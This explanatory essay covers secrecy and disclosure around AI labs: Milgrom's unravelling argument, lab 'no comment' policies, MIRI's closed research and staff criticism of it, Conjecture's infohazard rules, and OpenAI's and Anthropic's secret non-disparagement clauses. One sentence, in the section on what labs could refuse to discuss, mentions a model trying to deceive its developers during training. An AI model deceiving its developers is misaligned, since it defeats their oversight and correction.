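So far the researcher has been able to choose how often to refuse, but economists have a well-known argument that people with good news will undermine this choice by speaking up. In *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who knows how good his product is. The salesman can keep quiet or be vague, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman will end up revealing everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credited another economist, Sanford Grossman, with essentially the same argument.

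Suppose five labs have each tested a model for safety, and each got a different score from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest). Everybody knows that they ran the tests, but nobody has published. Readers assume that each model is average and give it a 3. The labs that scored 4 and 5 are unhappy with this, so they publish. Readers now know that the silent labs scored 1, 2 or 3, which is 2 on average, so the lab with a 3 publishes as well. The average for the remaining two is 1.5, so the lab with a 2 publishes. Everyone then knows that the last lab scored 1, even if it stays silent.

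Vague statements reveal information in the same way. If a salesman says his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer infers that the product doesn't exceed it by much, because otherwise the salesman would have said so.

The argument assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks, but publishing a safety test may help criminals. It also assumes that readers know the result exists and know what the speaker wants them to believe, as they do with a salesman.

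The argument changes a good deal when readers aren't sure that a lab has a result to publish. Suppose five more labs haven't tested their models, which would also score 3 on average. Readers can't distinguish these labs from the ones that are hiding a result. If only the labs with scores of 1 and 2 keep quiet, readers will expect a score of (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.6, from every silent lab. The labs with 1 and 2 are better off than if they had published, and the lab with a 3 still prefers to publish. So the unravelling stops before it forces the labs with the two most dangerous models to publish.

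A lab that consistently glomarizes can hide bad news among its good news, just as those two labs hid among the untested. But Milgrom's argument shows why such policies tend to break down. The researcher has the most to gain from making an exception when the truthful answer is "no". If she makes one every time, she ends up in the top row of the table, and her silence reveals that the answer is "yes".

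### What listeners actually infer

Real listeners aren't as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on how they were doing.

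Even moderate trust can stop the unravelling. If readers rate a silent lab 2.5 in the example above, the labs with scores of 1 and 2 will both keep quiet. Their true average is 1.5, so readers will think these models are, on average, a point safer than they are. A VoxEU article on this research concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

In the researcher's case, a careful listener should therefore arrive at 72%, and many people would arrive at a lower figure. She can't count on a lower figure from a journalist who covers AI companies, a rival lab or a foreign intelligence service, since they hear many refusals and often find out later what was behind them. Members of the public rarely get that practice. If a lab leaves out a bad result because it expects ordinary readers not to wonder about the omission, it is misleading them, and it can't excuse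 itself by saying that an economist would have guessed why the result was missing.

### What a lab could consistently refuse to discuss

An AI lab could announce in advance which subjects it never discusses. This would be easier for a lab than for a person at a dinner party, because people ask the lab about fairly few subjects.

**Unreleased models** are the best candidate for a blanket refusal to answer. Outsiders already assume that every lab is working on one, and few people need to know what it can do before it is available. A lab may also want to hide a "no", as the CIA did, because competitors would learn that the lab is behind. So the lab gives up less by refusing harmless questions than the table suggests. But companies like to talk about new models before they launch them. If a lab boasts about its next model in the spring and goes quiet about it in the summer, people will assume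 that something went wrong. A rule such as "we say nothing about a model until the day we announce it" would have to apply to the chief executive as well as the researchers.

Anthropic didn't follow a rule of always refusing to comment on leaks in March 2026. After a reporter found its leaked draft about Mythos, it confirmed that it was testing the model. The CIA had kept refusing to confirm or deny after its own leak, because an official statement would have removed the doubt that a leak leaves. Anthropic's answer was more candid and probably did little harm. But if the company declines to comment on the next leaked document, people will reasonably wonder what is different about it.

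A lab can easily refuse some questions about its training runs, such as when a run began or how many chips it used. Hardly anyone outside the industry is harmed by not knowing the answers, and the lab could decline to give them every time. It is much harder to refuse to say whether a model tried to deceive its developers during training, because labs where this didn't happen will want to say so, and the other labs' silence will start to look like an admission.

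**Security incidents** are the least suitable topic for a policy of refusing to confirm or deny. A lab that has lost customers' data has to warn them, and California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A lab might still refuse to discuss rumours of break-ins with journalists, as long as it promised to tell anyone affected within a fixed time. But the temptation to deny false rumours is very strong. Suppose there are twenty rumours a year and one is true. If the lab denies eighteen of the false ones, and says "no comment" to the true one and to a false one that arrived during a holiday, half its refusals will concern a real break-in, and reporters who keep a list will notice within a few years.

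The NSA has this problem with Persons A, B and C. Outsiders can make the same inference about individuals, for example when former employees who freely discuss everything else won't say whether they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

Agencies also undermine their own refusals by talking off the record. Dina Temple-Raston, who covered counterterrorism for the US broadcaster NPR, told Radiolab that the government might refuse to confirm or deny anything about drones in reply to a records request, then hold a conference call in which unnamed officials corrected reporters' drone stories. A lab has the same problem if it officially refuses to comment while its staff steer favoured journalists away from false stories, because those journalists will take silence as a sign that a story is true.

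Labs could copy the way agencies sometimes divide a request in two, dealing normally with whatever they have already acknowledged and refusing to confirm or deny the rest. The order in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026) quotes a letter of this kind, in which the CIA told a lawyer that it would neither confirm nor deny having records of any classified association with his client. A lab could tell a journalist, "Everything we've said about our models is on this page. We don't confirm or deny anything else about them." The lab could give this reply truthfully at any time, and the journalist would get something he can use.

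A policy of refusing to confirm or deny is easier to keep to if the person answering doesn't know the secret. A press officer who replies at once, before checking with anyone, will use the same words and take the same time whether the rumour is true or false. If she first spends two days in meetings with lawyers, the journalist may learn more from the delay than from her statement. A researcher who knows the secret should probably refer the journalist to the press officer, whether he asks about the secret or about something harmless.

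The lab could also recover some of the reassurance it gives up by publishing, at the end of each year, how many rumours of break-ins it had declined to discuss and how many of them had been true. If one in twenty had been true, readers would know that a refusal from this lab meant about a 5% chance of a real break-in, but not which refusal had hidden it. They would have to trust the lab's count, though, and in a year with only one or two rumours, the figures would reveal what the lab had declined to say.

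## What did secrecy do to trust inside AI safety research groups?

Some safety groups have kept secrets between colleagues and from their donors, as well as from the public. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley AI alignment nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would do most of its research in private. Former staff and outsiders have since argued publicly about how secrecy worked there.

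### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by executive director Nate Soares, called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares wanted researchers to become less confused about basic ideas, such as what it means for an AI system to aim at something. He couldn't tell beforehand whether such an insight would also help people build more powerful AI. Alignment research might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by giving each number a lower and an upper bound. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so research like it would be safe to publish. Alignment research might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but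 was central to the discovery of methods that can. Publishing that kind of research might do harm, and MIRI might need years to find out which kind it had.

He also thought that working in public made people think less well, because researchers shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't had time to consider. MIRI tried "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a tedious procedure and everyone's active support, and people reported thinking more freely there. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues right away and leave worrying about its dangers until before they published it. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders. One reader, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy "quite sensible" as a way to stay focused.

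Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get useful criticism and raise money. He said he was describing his reasoning, not giving an argument that should persuade any rational person.

MIRI announced the policy, so people knew it was keeping research secret, and anyone who disliked the arrangement could decline to fund MIRI or work there. But the policy set no date by which MIRI had to publish a result or reconsider keeping it secret. Soares thought staff would be better able to judge later what to share, though he admitted that delay would leave others less time to build on the work and might lead them to duplicate it.

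### A failure outsiders couldn't examine

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The post described the project only in general terms, so outsiders, including the donors who had given more than $6 million that year, couldn't tell either.

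The announcement is some evidence that people could believe what MIRI told them about its secret work. If Soares had written that the project was going well, nobody outside MIRI could have contradicted him. But he would have struggled to maintain that claim for long, because some of the people who had worked on the project were leaving.

Five years later, a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of the institute's outputs and costs. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader would have accepted the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason for the lack of such a list. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try odd things without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred a clearer product should give less.

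The employee also said that MIRI's forecasts of project success seemed fairly well calibrated, meaning that projects given a 20% chance succeeded about a fifth of the time. Outsiders can't check this if they never saw the forecasts. MIRI could let them check by publishing a hash of each forecast when staff make it, as Anthropic does with software flaws, and the forecast itself once the project ends.

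The employee thought MIRI's earlier research on the foundations of agency had been a clear success because many of its ideas became basic to discussions elsewhere. MIRI had published much of that work. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy made the later research worse, since the later project was also more speculative. But secrecy does keep other people from building on a project's ideas if the project stalls.

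MIRI now has less research to hide. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024), and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. The employee said MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default stance "years ago", but did not say whether it still applied. An institute depends more on being believed when it tries to convince the public of a danger than when it works quietly on mathematics, so MIRI's record of secrecy may matter more now than in 2018.

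### Colleagues who weren't supposed to ask

The most detailed criticism from inside is Jessica Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), the second of two posts about her time as a MIRI researcher. (An infohazard is information that would do harm if it spread.) She left in June 2017, more than a year before the announcement, so the secrecy she described was earlier and less formal.

Taylor says that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were to talk to Soares, who would put people with similar projects in touch. This rule extended consistent glomarization by preventing the questions that researchers would have had to refuse to answer. But admitting to a secret project would have revealed almost nothing about its content, and the rule discouraged the conversations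 that a small research group most needs.

Soares remembered the origin of the rule differently. He said researchers had wanted to do some private work and kept getting stuck on how much of it to hide, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Both memories could be roughly right, because an offer of help from the boss can easily sound like an order. A written rule would have settled which it was.

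Her more serious complaint was that staff couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary. MIRI made extraordinary claims about the importance of its work and withheld evidence for them on the grounds that it was too dangerous to share. A researcher would have needed to see that evidence to decide whether it was dangerous.

Secrecy can hide a misunderstanding, as one conversation shows. By Taylor's account, Soares told her that the pieces needed for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) were probably already known, and that somebody only had to put them together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She thought he was implying that he knew of a design. Soares later replied that he hadn't meant to call this likely, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a design that worked. In an ordinary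 workplace, she could have asked what he had in mind and quickly learned that he had no design. Here she expected him to keep a design secret, so his silence about the details was consistent with her mistaken belief.

Taylor pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge, as mathematicians did in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries when they used secret methods to win public contests. A commenter thought MIRI would have been foolish to demonstrate anything of the kind, given what it was afraid of. That may be so, since a demonstration can show rivals that something is possible. But Taylor answered that MIRI then shouldn't expect people to believe it, which also seems right.

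Taylor had also begun to doubt what her managers said when no secret was involved. In 2017 she objected to a statement about OpenAI on MIRI's blog, which she thought misleading. She says Soares insisted that it wasn't a lie, because "excited" could describe a strong feeling without implying a happy one. In 2021 he acknowledged posting "political banalities" on the blog. Taylor didn't conclude that he lied to colleagues, but she no longer knew where he drew the line. Although the statement was meant for outsiders, she trusted him somewhat less after it, and as an employee she had to take his word on much larger questions.

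Other people disputed much of this. Soares, replying to Taylor's first post, thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt that she had misunderstood him in several places, as he said she regularly had when they worked together. He was reluctant to say even this because it might make others afraid to criticise a former employer. In a point-by-point response to the second post, a commenter complained that Taylor often presented her inferences as events. The commenter also rejected her comparison of the no-asking rule to the methods of a cult, arguing that cults keep members apart so that they can't compare notes about mistreatment, whereas this rule covered only research. Taylor replied that some of the research was about how to make decisions, which people would also need in order to discuss whether the secrecy made sense.

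A later team that Soares mentored had similar trouble. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa said he was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output. The team had kept ideas private partly for fear that Soares's way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up its progress. One member later put the chance of this at very roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, lower than the team had once assumed, and thought the team should have shared more. Soares said that he had let one member, Vivek Hebbar, decide what to share, and that he had perhaps failed to make this clear to the others. The team may therefore have kept more secret than anyone had required.

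### An unanswered application

Secrecy can also make ordinary disorganization look like deceit. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, an applicant for a programming job says MIRI told her the pandemic had disrupted its hiring, and it put her on a list of people to contact when hiring resumed. Nobody contacted her, though MIRI hired at least three other people in the meantime. She concluded that MIRI no longer needed programmers and was using the pandemic as an excuse.

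A former employee who had handled some of the applications gave a more mundane explanation. MIRI tracked candidates, but nobody checked whether any had been forgotten, and people who were hard to evaluate often waited a long time or never got a reply. The applicant wasn't satisfied, because she had publicly reminded MIRI in February 2021. The former employee's explanation still seems more likely, since it accounts for the silence and the out-of-date job advertisements the applicant complained about without anyone having lied. But MIRI wasn't publishing research, so she had little else to judge it by, and she had read that people close to it had worked out when lying was acceptable.

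The applicant thought meta-honesty made this worse. In Yudkowsky's examples, the person asking about honesty is the more powerful one, and she doubted an employee would ever put such questions to a boss. She added that asking is insulting in a culture where people assume good faith, and that newcomers can't keep track of everyone's exceptions. Once you have caught someone lying, you also need more than their word that they are meta-honest. Her point about power is the hardest to answer. Taylor did challenge her boss about an apparently misleading statement, but his answer made her trust him less. The applicant said her own trust had recovered a little after she saw some MIRI employees being honest when it was inconvenient.

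### Conjecture's written rules

In July 2022 the alignment company Conjecture published detailed rules for handling its own secrets in *Conjecture internal infohazard policy*. It said it was sharing them because few people had turned the many discussions of infohazards into rules an organisation could follow. Christiano and Yudkowsky were among the outsiders who commented on drafts.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. But staff may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique.

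The policy sorts information into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | How it moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list, who may include outsiders | Every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture's staff | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
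| Public | Everyone | Conjecture assumes it can't be taken back |

The coordinator, who was the chief executive, knows every secret and can veto adding a person to a list. Staff who leak on purpose, including senior managers, lose their jobs. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is accused, in which case the next manager in line decides.

Staff on a secret project may tell colleagues that they are on one, but nothing more. This avoids the problem with the rule Taylor remembered because nobody has to pretend or avoid the subject. If outsiders ask directly, staff should say that they are following a policy that hides things and explain why. Conjecture calls this "meta-honesty", but it is simpler than Yudkowsky's version because it asks people to admit that they have secrets rather than describe when they would lie.

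The policy has more safeguards against publishing too much than against hiding too much. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Trusted outsiders review information before it becomes public, but the policy doesn't require any outside review of what stays secret. Staff are also supposed to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, which makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer records for anyone who later wants to check whether the secrecy was justified.

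The secrets also don't expire. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and update the access lists, but a secret stays secret until everyone on the project agrees to release it. If each member independently had a 10% chance of objecting, a team of five would agree 59% of the time and a team of ten only 35%. Giving everyone a veto makes sense when a mistaken release can't be undone. But MIRI's experience suggests that keeping a secret can also be a mistake, and a default date for reconsidering each secret would at least make someone justify keeping it.

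Conjecture's rules are clearer than anything Taylor or Kwa's team seem to have had, but they record what the company intended, not whether its staff trusted one another more as a result. The accounts of MIRI describe what a few people experienced, and people with a grievance are more likely to write such posts than people who were content. We know about the researchers who liked the closed rooms mainly from Soares's summary of what they told him. MIRI also had speculative projects, informal management and leaders who expected catastrophe, any of which could have strained trust even without secrecy. Separating these causes would require similar groups that did the same work in the open, and safety research has had too few groups for that.

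## What happens when a promise of silence must itself be kept secret?

After Jessica Taylor left MIRI, she could describe its secrecy in public. But for years, most people who left OpenAI had signed an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention this non-disparagement clause.

### The exit papers

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the agreements in May 2024, shortly after several senior people had left OpenAI. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her explanation that outsiders were speculating about the reasons because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". The agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the equity they had already earned,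 often worth millions of dollars.

Companies often pay departing staff for a promise like this, and someone who values her freedom to speak can turn the money down. Departing OpenAI employees got nothing extra for signing, only the right to keep what they thought was already theirs. They also had little warning, because their earlier paperwork said only that they would have to sign a "general release" when they left, which normally means the two sides give up legal claims against each other.

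Piper obtained documents showing how OpenAI pressed people to sign. The company's rules gave them sixty days, but in two cases she reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version. OpenAI then told him that without a signature he couldn't take part in its tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity, which meant he would keep his stake but might never be able to sell it.

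Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. The first statement may well be true, but it resembles the misleading truths that buyers told in the land negotiations, because the company would never have to carry out its threat if nearly everyone gave in to it.

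The second is harder to judge. Piper's next article included incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Altman had signed them, but chief executives sign documents they haven't read, so his signature shows only that he had the chance to know. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". Markov had been an employee at the time, but by 2025 he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

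Within a week, OpenAI promised to drop the clauses from its standard papers and to release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a statement that Quartz reprinted. A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of its past employees.

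### What the silence meant to outsiders

If 500 people leave a company, are free to talk and hardly ever complain, an outsider can reasonably think there isn't much to complain about. If all 500 have promised not to complain, their silence is no evidence of that, because they would be silent whatever they thought. An ordinary non-disparagement clause does the outsider limited harm, because he can find out about it and stop treating the silence as a good sign. If the clause itself is secret, he will go on treating the silence as a good sign, with no reason to ask whether the former employees promised it.

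The former employees may not have wanted to mislead anyone, but OpenAI's agreement stopped them from revealing that they had promised to stay silent, and outsiders needed to know that to interpret their silence correctly.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post of 30 May 2024, tried to find out how many people this affected. It listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed, only five of whom had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Some on the list now had jobs judging AI companies, including at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. The post argued that it was hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI while a contract forbade them to share criticism of a leading lab.

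Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of these agreements, thought this overstated the problem. He wrote that people in such jobs rarely need to disparage a company and usually avoid it anyway so as not to seem partisan. A reader replied that a hidden reason to stay silent matters a great deal when such a person does feel compelled to speak. Hilton agreed and said his first comment had come across too strongly. An evaluator may go years without needing to say that a lab has behaved badly, but the public relies on her to say so when it happens.

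### Canaries

A warrant canary is a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order to hand over its customers' data. The name comes from the canaries miners took underground, which collapsed from poisonous gas before people noticed it. If an order comes, the company is forbidden to mention it, but can take the statement down and let readers infer that it received one. Supporters rely on US law, which makes it much easier for the government to forbid speech than to force someone to say something false.

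The LessWrong post adapted this to exit agreements. It asked former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company to say so, and offered to record their answers in a public spreadsheet. A warrant canary works only if the company posts it before the order arrives, but the former staff didn't need to have prepared anything. If Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them and Alice says nothing, people will begin to wonder whether she is still bound.

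How much a reader should infer from someone's silence depends on how many of the people who are free to speak do so. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice is still under the clause. If 90% of those who are free say so, then by the same reasoning as for refusals to answer, her silence should raise his estimate to about 71%. If half of them speak, it should rise to 33%. If only 1% do, it stays at about 20%. When the post appeared, the real figure was probably closer to 1% than to 50%, so the silence of the other 495 people was almost no evidence of whether any one of them was still under the clause.

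Piper gave better evidence in the comments. Before the releases, she had talked to about half a dozen former employees, all of whom later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had confirmed the same. People who left before 2019 hadn't reliably received an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and was still under the clause, except where it was mutual. This isn't conclusive, since anyone still under the agreement would have had to break it to tell her. But she had published a way to reach her anonymously, and she thought such a person would probably have used it.

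Three of the people the post had named as possible signers, including the research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, replied that they had never signed. But a canary can fail in several ways. Hilton suspected that some people had signed without noticing the clause, and one of them could honestly but wrongly announce that she was free of it. A commenter pointed out that private contracts can require speech as well as forbid it, so a company might write future agreements to counter canaries, though it would look absurd suing someone for failing to lie. Governments have more power, and another commenter noted that Australia had in some cases made it illegal to disclose whether an order existed.

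Some LessWrong users preferred to post their canaries in advance. One drafted a dated statement, to be updated at least once a year, saying that its writer had signed no agreement whose existence they couldn't mention. This is probably the fairest version, because an employer can read the statement before offering anyone a secret agreement and so can hardly complain of a broken promise if the statement later disappears.

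### Released, but not allowed to say so

Few people spoke up, partly because OpenAI released some of them from the non-disparagement clause without clearly releasing them from the promise to keep it secret. One had worked there in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit and its staff had no equity to lose. The company's email released this person only from the promises not to criticise OpenAI or poach its staff. They wanted to announce this, but noticed that doing so would reveal the clause, which they still weren't allowed to mention. So they said nothing in public and wrote to the company's HR department for permission, which it gave.

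Employees who left later seem to have had an easier time. Their emails stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the secrecy requirement too. The 2017 employee conceded that they may have been unusually cautious. But people who take their promises seriously are the most likely to be this cautious, and until they got permission, outsiders couldn't distinguish them from people OpenAI had refused to release.

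Hilton suggested more ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Some people were still deciding what to say, most didn't want to be associated with a controversy, and OpenAI might still have had ways to retaliate.

### How much did the clause suppress?

The LessWrong post originally took the agreement to forbid anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. Hilton read it more narrowly. The broad reading came from a separate provision against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors, which he thought only stopped people from taking those relationships to another business. The post, which wasn't written by lawyers, added a note on 1 June that he might be right. On his reading, a former employee could have helped to write a law that cost OpenAI a lot of money, but she still couldn't have made derogatory statements meant to harm its reputation. If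 she had, she would have been liable for any resulting damages.

Hilton also thought OpenAI would have looked so bad in court that the clause worked mainly by making people feel constrained. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, had signed the agreement and described its effect on her. She had assumed that it couldn't possibly cover true and reasonable criticism, and recent legal advice was that it was probably unenforceable. She didn't recall ever worrying about the money. The agreement probably still affected her a little, because she wanted labs to see that she kept to what she signed, so that they would trust her with confidential information.

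She thought other pressures did more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on anything a person saw inside a lab, so a non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public facts. Labs also have informal power over their critics. They can lose interest in working with a critic, apply their confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

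Barnes is probably right about this. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the dispute was over sensitive information, and a ban on non-disparagement clauses wouldn't have helped them. But outsiders can allow for the pressures on her list, because people know that evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and need the labs' cooperation, whereas they couldn't allow for a clause they had never heard of. So the clause could badly mislead METR's readers about how free she was to speak, even if it hardly changed what she wrote.

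### Anthropic's secret clauses

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had done something similar. He was confident, from private information, that it had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. He wasn't aware of any threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

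Habryka was also protecting a secret, the identity of his sources. When readers asked how often Anthropic had done this, he declined to guess because the answer might help identify them. Another reader asked him to confirm or deny that his information came from someone who had broken a contract, and he refused, giving glomarization as one of his reasons. The reader had no sympathy for Anthropic, but wanted people to be able to rely on one another's promises to keep secrets. Someone else replied that if someone had broken an agreement, Anthropic had lifted it as soon as it found out. That would partly excuse a source who had good reason to expect Anthropic to do so. But it would be risky to accept this excuse as a general rule, because people tempted to break a promise can persuade themselves that the other side wouldn't mind.

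Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the company's behalf that it had never tied these clauses to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He also said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

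In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda published the wording of the agreement he had signed on leaving Anthropic in mid-2022. Both sides clearly promised to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Habryka, who had seen similar wording, asked whether McCandlish's reply was a lie. A former employee who had signed one of these agreements thought McCandlish might not have known about them. McCandlish later wrote, in a comment in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic wasn't claiming it had never offered a confidential clause. Habryka still wanted Anthropic to say outright that it had. A second statement that only denies having denied something doesn't restore much trust after a careless or evasive first one.

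In other respects Anthropic treated Nanda much better than OpenAI treated its departing employees. He received a cash payment, which he could have refused without losing anything he had earned. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated several changes for him, though Nanda didn't ask to change this clause. The agreement allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked to be released, Anthropic released him from both the clause and the secrecy.

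Once he was free to speak, Nanda said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to push AI's abilities forward, and hadn't explained its position on this clearly enough. Anyone who learned of the clause and guessed that it hid a scandal would have been wrong, at least about him. When outsiders know that a company uses secret clauses, they can't tell whether a former employee is content or barred from criticizing it, and the company loses the benefit of honest praise.

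The secrecy may have started as legal habit. A startup founder wrote that the two severance templates he had received, one from a law firm and one from an investor, both contained a non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the whole agreement confidential. Companies mainly want confidentiality so that other departing employees won't demand the same payment. On this account, Anthropic's lawyers hid the non-disparagement clause by accident while hiding the payment. That makes the company's motives look better, though outsiders would have been just as badly informed.

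Several current and former Anthropic employees responded with canaries of their own. One wrote that they had left in June 2023 and weren't under any such agreement. Another reader pointed out that this was also true of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been offered OpenAI's agreement and refused it, so the denial left open whether Anthropic had offered one. The former employee then added that Anthropic had never offered them one.

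Anthropic has since written its promise into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for managing the dangers of its models. Under the July 2026 version, a non-disparagement clause may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. Anthropic could still pay someone not to criticise its treatment of customers, for example, but that person could reveal that it had done so. Anthropic can change the policy, though it promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

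### Law and company policy

The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities law violations to the commission. A contract that bars a former employee from telling anyone "directly or indirectly" about its terms could well do that. The SEC generally won't confirm or deny that it is investigating a company, so a complaint can progress far without the public hearing about it.

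California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier AI models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who could act on it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the law covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't protect those who go to a journalist, and it isn't clear that it protects anyone who has already left the company.

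Longterm Wiki lists two other measures. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers or violations to regulators or Congress, and employment contracts could not waive those rights. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies from August 2026, extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to reports of breaches of the act. These protections cover former workers, and employers can't override them by contract. In some cases they also cover going public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

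These rules make secret agreements less dangerous, because an employee can report a serious hazard to a regulator whatever she has signed. They do much less to correct an outsider who reads silence as approval. A former employee who thinks her lab is careless, but hasn't seen it break a law or create a catastrophic danger, could still promise never to say so. Only a rule like the one in Anthropic's policy, which lets people reveal the clause itself, corrects the outsider's mistake.

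Labs have also begun to publish their internal rules for raising concerns. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to do so, in October 2024, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers worries about AI safety and treats retaliation as misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

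Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025. Anthropic has since released one on breaches of its scaling policy. Staff can report these breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published their whistleblower policies when AIWI compared the companies. According to The Information, AIWI asked one unnamed company to publish its policy, and the company sent a cease-and-desist letter instead.

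A published reporting policy helps an employee who wants to complain inside the company, but readers outside still can't see whether anyone has. Barnes favoured an idea of Paul Christiano's in which a lab would mark some of its public statements, such as a promise to pause development if a model reached a certain level of ability, and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to see. If staff trusted the anonymity, a lack of objections to a marked statement would be some evidence that it was accurate, though silence about unmarked statements would mean little.

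### Which agreements remain?

The agreements known to remain are mutual. Piper wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's exception for these applied to Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, and probably to the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that it covered only that group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Anthropic said it would honor its own obligations under mutual agreements, but it told everyone who had signed a non-disparagement clause that they could say they had signed.

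If Piper was right, some of the people running Anthropic may have promised not to criticise OpenAI. Such a promise may be part of the reason when Anthropic's founders are polite about OpenAI.

Some releases may also not hold up in court. Barnes pointed out that hers came in an informal email, while the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. Nobody outside the labs can give a complete count of secret clauses, because a clause that everyone obeys leaves no public trace.

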